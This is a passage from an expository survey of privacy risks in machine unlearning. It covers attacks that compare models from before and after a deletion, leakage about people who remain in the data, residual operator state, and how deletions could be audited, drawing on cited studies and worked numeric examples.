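This remedy replaces exactness with an approximate guarantee. The operator has to add noise to predictions, and each prediction uses up part of a fixed privacy budget. With a total budget of ε = 0.5, δ = 10⁻⁶ and 0.001 per prediction, the formula from Gupta and colleagues allows about 2,260 predictions before everything needs retraining. At that noise level, one of the voting methods they suggest picks the majority between two labels 99% of the time only if the majority leads by about 9,200 networks. They concede that their constants give no useful guarantee in most realistic settings. In their experiments, much less noise during training was enough to stop the attack with a modest loss of accuracy, though stopping one attack does not rule out others.

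Chourasia and Shah (2022) go further in *Forget Unlearning*, arguing that even full retraining fails to protect the deleted person when deletion requests depend on the model. Suppose the model is the sum of people's numbers, and people react to it by a known rule. If the sum is negative, everyone with a negative number leaves. Otherwise, everyone with a positive number leaves.

| Original data | First sum | Who leaves | New sum |
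|---|---|---|---|
| −2, −1, 2 | −1 | −2 and −1 | 2 |
| −2, 1, 2 | 1 | 1 and 2 | −2 |

Someone who knows the rule and sees only the new sum can tell whether the deleted number was −1 or 1, even though the update matches retraining exactly. Chourasia and Shah therefore propose that the new model should be close to a random result that depends neither on the deleted record nor on requests that the record influenced. They prove that meeting this standard requires protecting the privacy of the people who are still in the data.

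Cohen, Kohen and colleagues (2026) reply in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* that such a definition rules out even an exact sum or a public bulletin board. Suppose Alice posts a message that mentions Bob, and Bob leaves the board because of it. Deleting the message does not bring Bob back, so his absence remains as a trace of what Alice wrote. In both examples the information passes through other people's decisions, and the operator could have prevented that only by revealing less from the start. Chourasia and Shah are right that the deleted person is exposed, but the unprotected first release causes this more than the deletion does.

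### Comparing the model before and after

Someone who has both the old and new models can compare them. If the model stores a sum, the difference is the deleted example's contribution. In the ten-salary example, anyone who sees both means can calculate the deleted salary as 10 × 86,506 − 9 × 53,473, or about $383,800.

Bertran, Tang and colleagues do the same with linear regression in *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning* (2024). Multiplying the change in the coefficients by XᵀX + λI gives the deleted row of inputs, scaled by the new model's error on that row. In the earlier ridge example with inputs 1, 2 and 3, this matrix was the number 15, and deleting the third row lowered the coefficient by 0.6. The product is 9, the deleted input (3) times the new model's error on that row (7 − 3 × 4/3 = 3).

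An attacker could not split a single number, such as 9, into its two factors. But most regressions include a constant column in which every row has a 1, so the product's entry for that column is the error itself. If the product is (0.02, 1.04, 2.9), dividing by 0.02 gives (1, 52, 145), where 52 and 145 might be a patient's age and blood pressure. The attacker doesn't know the matrix but can estimate it from public data of the same kind.

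Bertran and colleagues fitted ridge regressions to income data from three US states, deleted one person at a time and retrained in full. The models explained only about 30% of the variation in income, and an ordinary membership inference attack on one of them did little better than guessing. But given the models from before and after a deletion, the researchers' attack reconstructed the deleted record almost perfectly. It also recovered recognisable versions of deleted images from simple classifiers, though less precisely, because the attack's formula is only approximate for models other than linear regression.

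That attack needs the parameters, but *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) assumes the attacker can only query the two models and see the probability they give to each class. The attacker already has a person's record and wants to know whether the operator deleted it. The attacker trains similar models on other data, deletes examples from them, and trains a classifier to recognise how predictions for a deleted example change.

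Chen and colleagues deleted examples by full retraining, so the deletions in the table are exact. AUC is the probability that the attack ranks a random deleted example above a random example that was never in the data, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Dataset and model | AUC, ordinary attack on the old model | AUC, attack on both models |
|---|---|---|
| Adult (census incomes), decision tree | 0.497 | 0.882 |
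| Adult, small neural network | 0.503 | 0.506 |
| Accident, decision tree | 0.501 | 0.929 |
| Insta-NY, logistic regression | 0.490 | 0.983 |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 0.496 | 0.511 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 0.630 | 0.881 |

The risk varies a great deal between models. Chen and colleagues think decision trees are so exposed because a deletion can change the structure of the tree. They generally trained each model on 5,000 examples. One example has more influence among 5,000 than among a million, so models trained on much larger sets are presumably safer.

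*Deletion Inference, Reconstruction, and Compliance in Machine (Un)Learning* (2022) also finds that simple attacks on the two models can pick out deleted examples. These attacks work because a model usually fits its training data better than other data. In 2026, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found the same for their ridge regressions. With access to both models, the attack reached an AUC of 0.953 when they deleted 250 examples at once and 0.9998 when they deleted one. They had deliberately overfit these models so that there would be something to leak.

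Chen and colleagues stopped their attack by revealing less, whether by publishing only the predicted label, smoothing the probabilities, or training with differential privacy. Publishing only the highest probability did not stop it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that publishing only labels helped on an image dataset with 10 classes but not on one with 100.

Chourasia and Shah leave before-and-after comparisons out of their analysis, arguing that the right to be forgotten does not cover information the operator published before the request. This limit is reasonable, since no update can recall copies of the old model, and full retraining leaks just as much. Still, the income models show that a deletion request can expose someone whom the old model alone would not have exposed. An operator can reduce this risk by processing requests in batches, so that a change in a sum reveals only the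 batch's total, but the attack on ridge regression still worked well at 250 deletions.

### People who did not ask for deletion

A deletion can also reveal someone else's data. Cohen and colleagues use the median as an example. Suppose five salaries are 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 thousand, and the operator publishes the median, 50. The person who earns 70 then has their data deleted. With an even number of salaries, the rule in their example publishes the lower of the two middle values, which is now 40, the exact salary of someone who didn't request deletion.

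An exact median reveals somebody's salary even without deletions, so Cohen and colleagues also look at tasks that an operator can perform once without compromising privacy. In one, the operator publishes an approximate count of the values whose number of occurrences leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Suppose an attacker has contributed 30 copies of the value 17 and wants to know whether anyone else has it.

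- With 30 copies the remainder is 0, or 1 if another person also has 17, so the value does not count either way.
- The attacker deletes two copies. The remainder is now 1, or 2 if another person has 17, so the published count rises by one only in the second case.
- The attacker deletes a third copy, which restores the original situation, and moves on to another value.

Noise in the published count hides the answer to a single query, but an attacker can combine many queries to reconstruct most of the dataset unless the noise is large. This version of the attack needs a very large number of planted examples. Cohen and colleagues construct another task where that number can grow arbitrarily slowly with the size of the dataset. Any method that imitates retraining is vulnerable to the attack.

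One proposed definition instead protects the people whose data remains. It requires that a series of deletions reveal nothing about the remaining data beyond what the first model and the deleted values already reveal. An exact sum meets this definition, because anyone who knows the first sum and the deleted numbers can compute the later sums.

Experiments on neural networks also suggest a risk to the people whose data remains. In *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*, Fu, Naderloui and colleagues (2026) deleted images by full retraining and ran an ordinary membership attack before and after. On CIFAR-10, the attack recognised 80.27% of the remaining training images before deletion and 90.87% after. These figures omit false alarms, so part of the rise could come from the attack labelling more images of every kind as training data. Fu and colleagues also built an attack that uses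 the models from before and after deletion to sort examples into deleted, remaining and never used. It was right 95.6% of the time against SISA on a dataset of small photographs.

Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Dual-View Inference Attack* why the comparison helps. After a deletion, a network's predictions for the remaining training examples barely change, because it has memorised them, while its predictions for unseen examples change more. A steady prediction therefore suggests that an example is still in the training data. In their scenario, the attacker is the person who requested the deletion, who may legitimately have access to both models to check that it took place.

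### What the operator still holds

Saved training states can contain more information about a person than the model does. The starting centres in k-means are actual data points, and the leaves of a DaRE forest point to individual records. In Tavory and colleagues' system, if two examples share a bin and one is deleted, the stored sum is the other's exact value.

After a deletion, the operator has to update stored state such as XᵀX, even if the model stays the same, and delete any old copies. An operator who keeps a backup of the old XᵀX can subtract the new one from it. If X has a column of ones, one row of the difference is the deleted row.

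Chourasia and Shah prove that if a guarantee covers only the published model, an algorithm can keep every release close to retraining and still reveal a deleted record over many releases, because its secret state leaks a little information each time. This can happen even if each release has exactly the same distribution as retraining. Suppose the deleted record is a yes-or-no answer, and retraining just produces a fair coin flip. After the deletion, the operator publishes a coin flip. After the next request, the operator publishes the same result if the deleted answer was yes and the opposite result if it was no. Each release on its own is a fair coin flip, as in retraining, but the two together reveal the answer.

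Chourasia and Shah conclude that deletion should not rely on any secret state that depends on the data, which would exclude most of the fast exact methods. For independent requests, it is also enough to require the state to match retraining along with the model, as Ginart and colleagues do, because the state then contains nothing about the deleted example that a retrained state would not.

Tuning can also leave a trace, as with the penalty λ in ridge regression. In their main experiments, Bertran and colleagues chose λ on the full data and kept it when they retrained without the deleted person, because they considered this the realistic case. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the winning λ usually won by a single validation example, so one person's data can change the choice. They also cite Suriyakumar and Wilson (2022) for the finding that approximate unlearning fails when the operator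 selects the model by cross-validation.

A choice among eight values of λ carries at most three bits of information, far less than a medical record. But most systems have many settings. Some choices also leave no record, such as an analyst's decision to drop a column after looking at a chart, so no program can repeat them after a deletion.

### What an audit could check

An auditor cannot tell from a finished model whether the operator carried out a deletion request, and the operator can forge a training log, so the auditor has to examine the procedure, including the code, the data and the saved state.

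For a deterministic method with whole-number sums, an auditor can check deletions by confirming that the people who withdrew are no longer in the dataset, retraining on the remaining data, and comparing the result with the operator's model and state bit for bit. The audit requires a full retraining, but one audit can cover all deletions so far, because the current totals should equal those computed from everyone still in the data. The audit cannot rule out that the operator kept other copies of the data or of old models.

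For a randomised method, the auditor would have to run both the deletion and full retraining many times and compare how often each result occurs. One possible model is the accuracy test that Gupta and colleagues used against SISA, which has an expected rate of exactly one half under retraining. Reliably detecting a true rate of 0.6 takes about 200 runs, and detecting 0.51 takes about 20,000. A test of one property can still miss errors in others. For instance, an accuracy test would probably not reveal the missing thresholds in DaRE forests. Such tests can find mistakes, but only a proof can establish exactness, and the auditor then has to check that the code does what the proof assumes.

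The auditor should also check when the operator fixed the random numbers. An operator who can choose them after a request arrives can look for ones that leave the model unchanged. The operator could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the random numbers and the saved state at training time, which would make any later change detectable.

If the operator stores sums over the training data, a person whose data was removed could check the deletion, since the old totals minus the new ones should equal their contribution. Publishing both totals would reveal that contribution to everyone else, but the operator could show the difference only to that person, who already knows what it contains.
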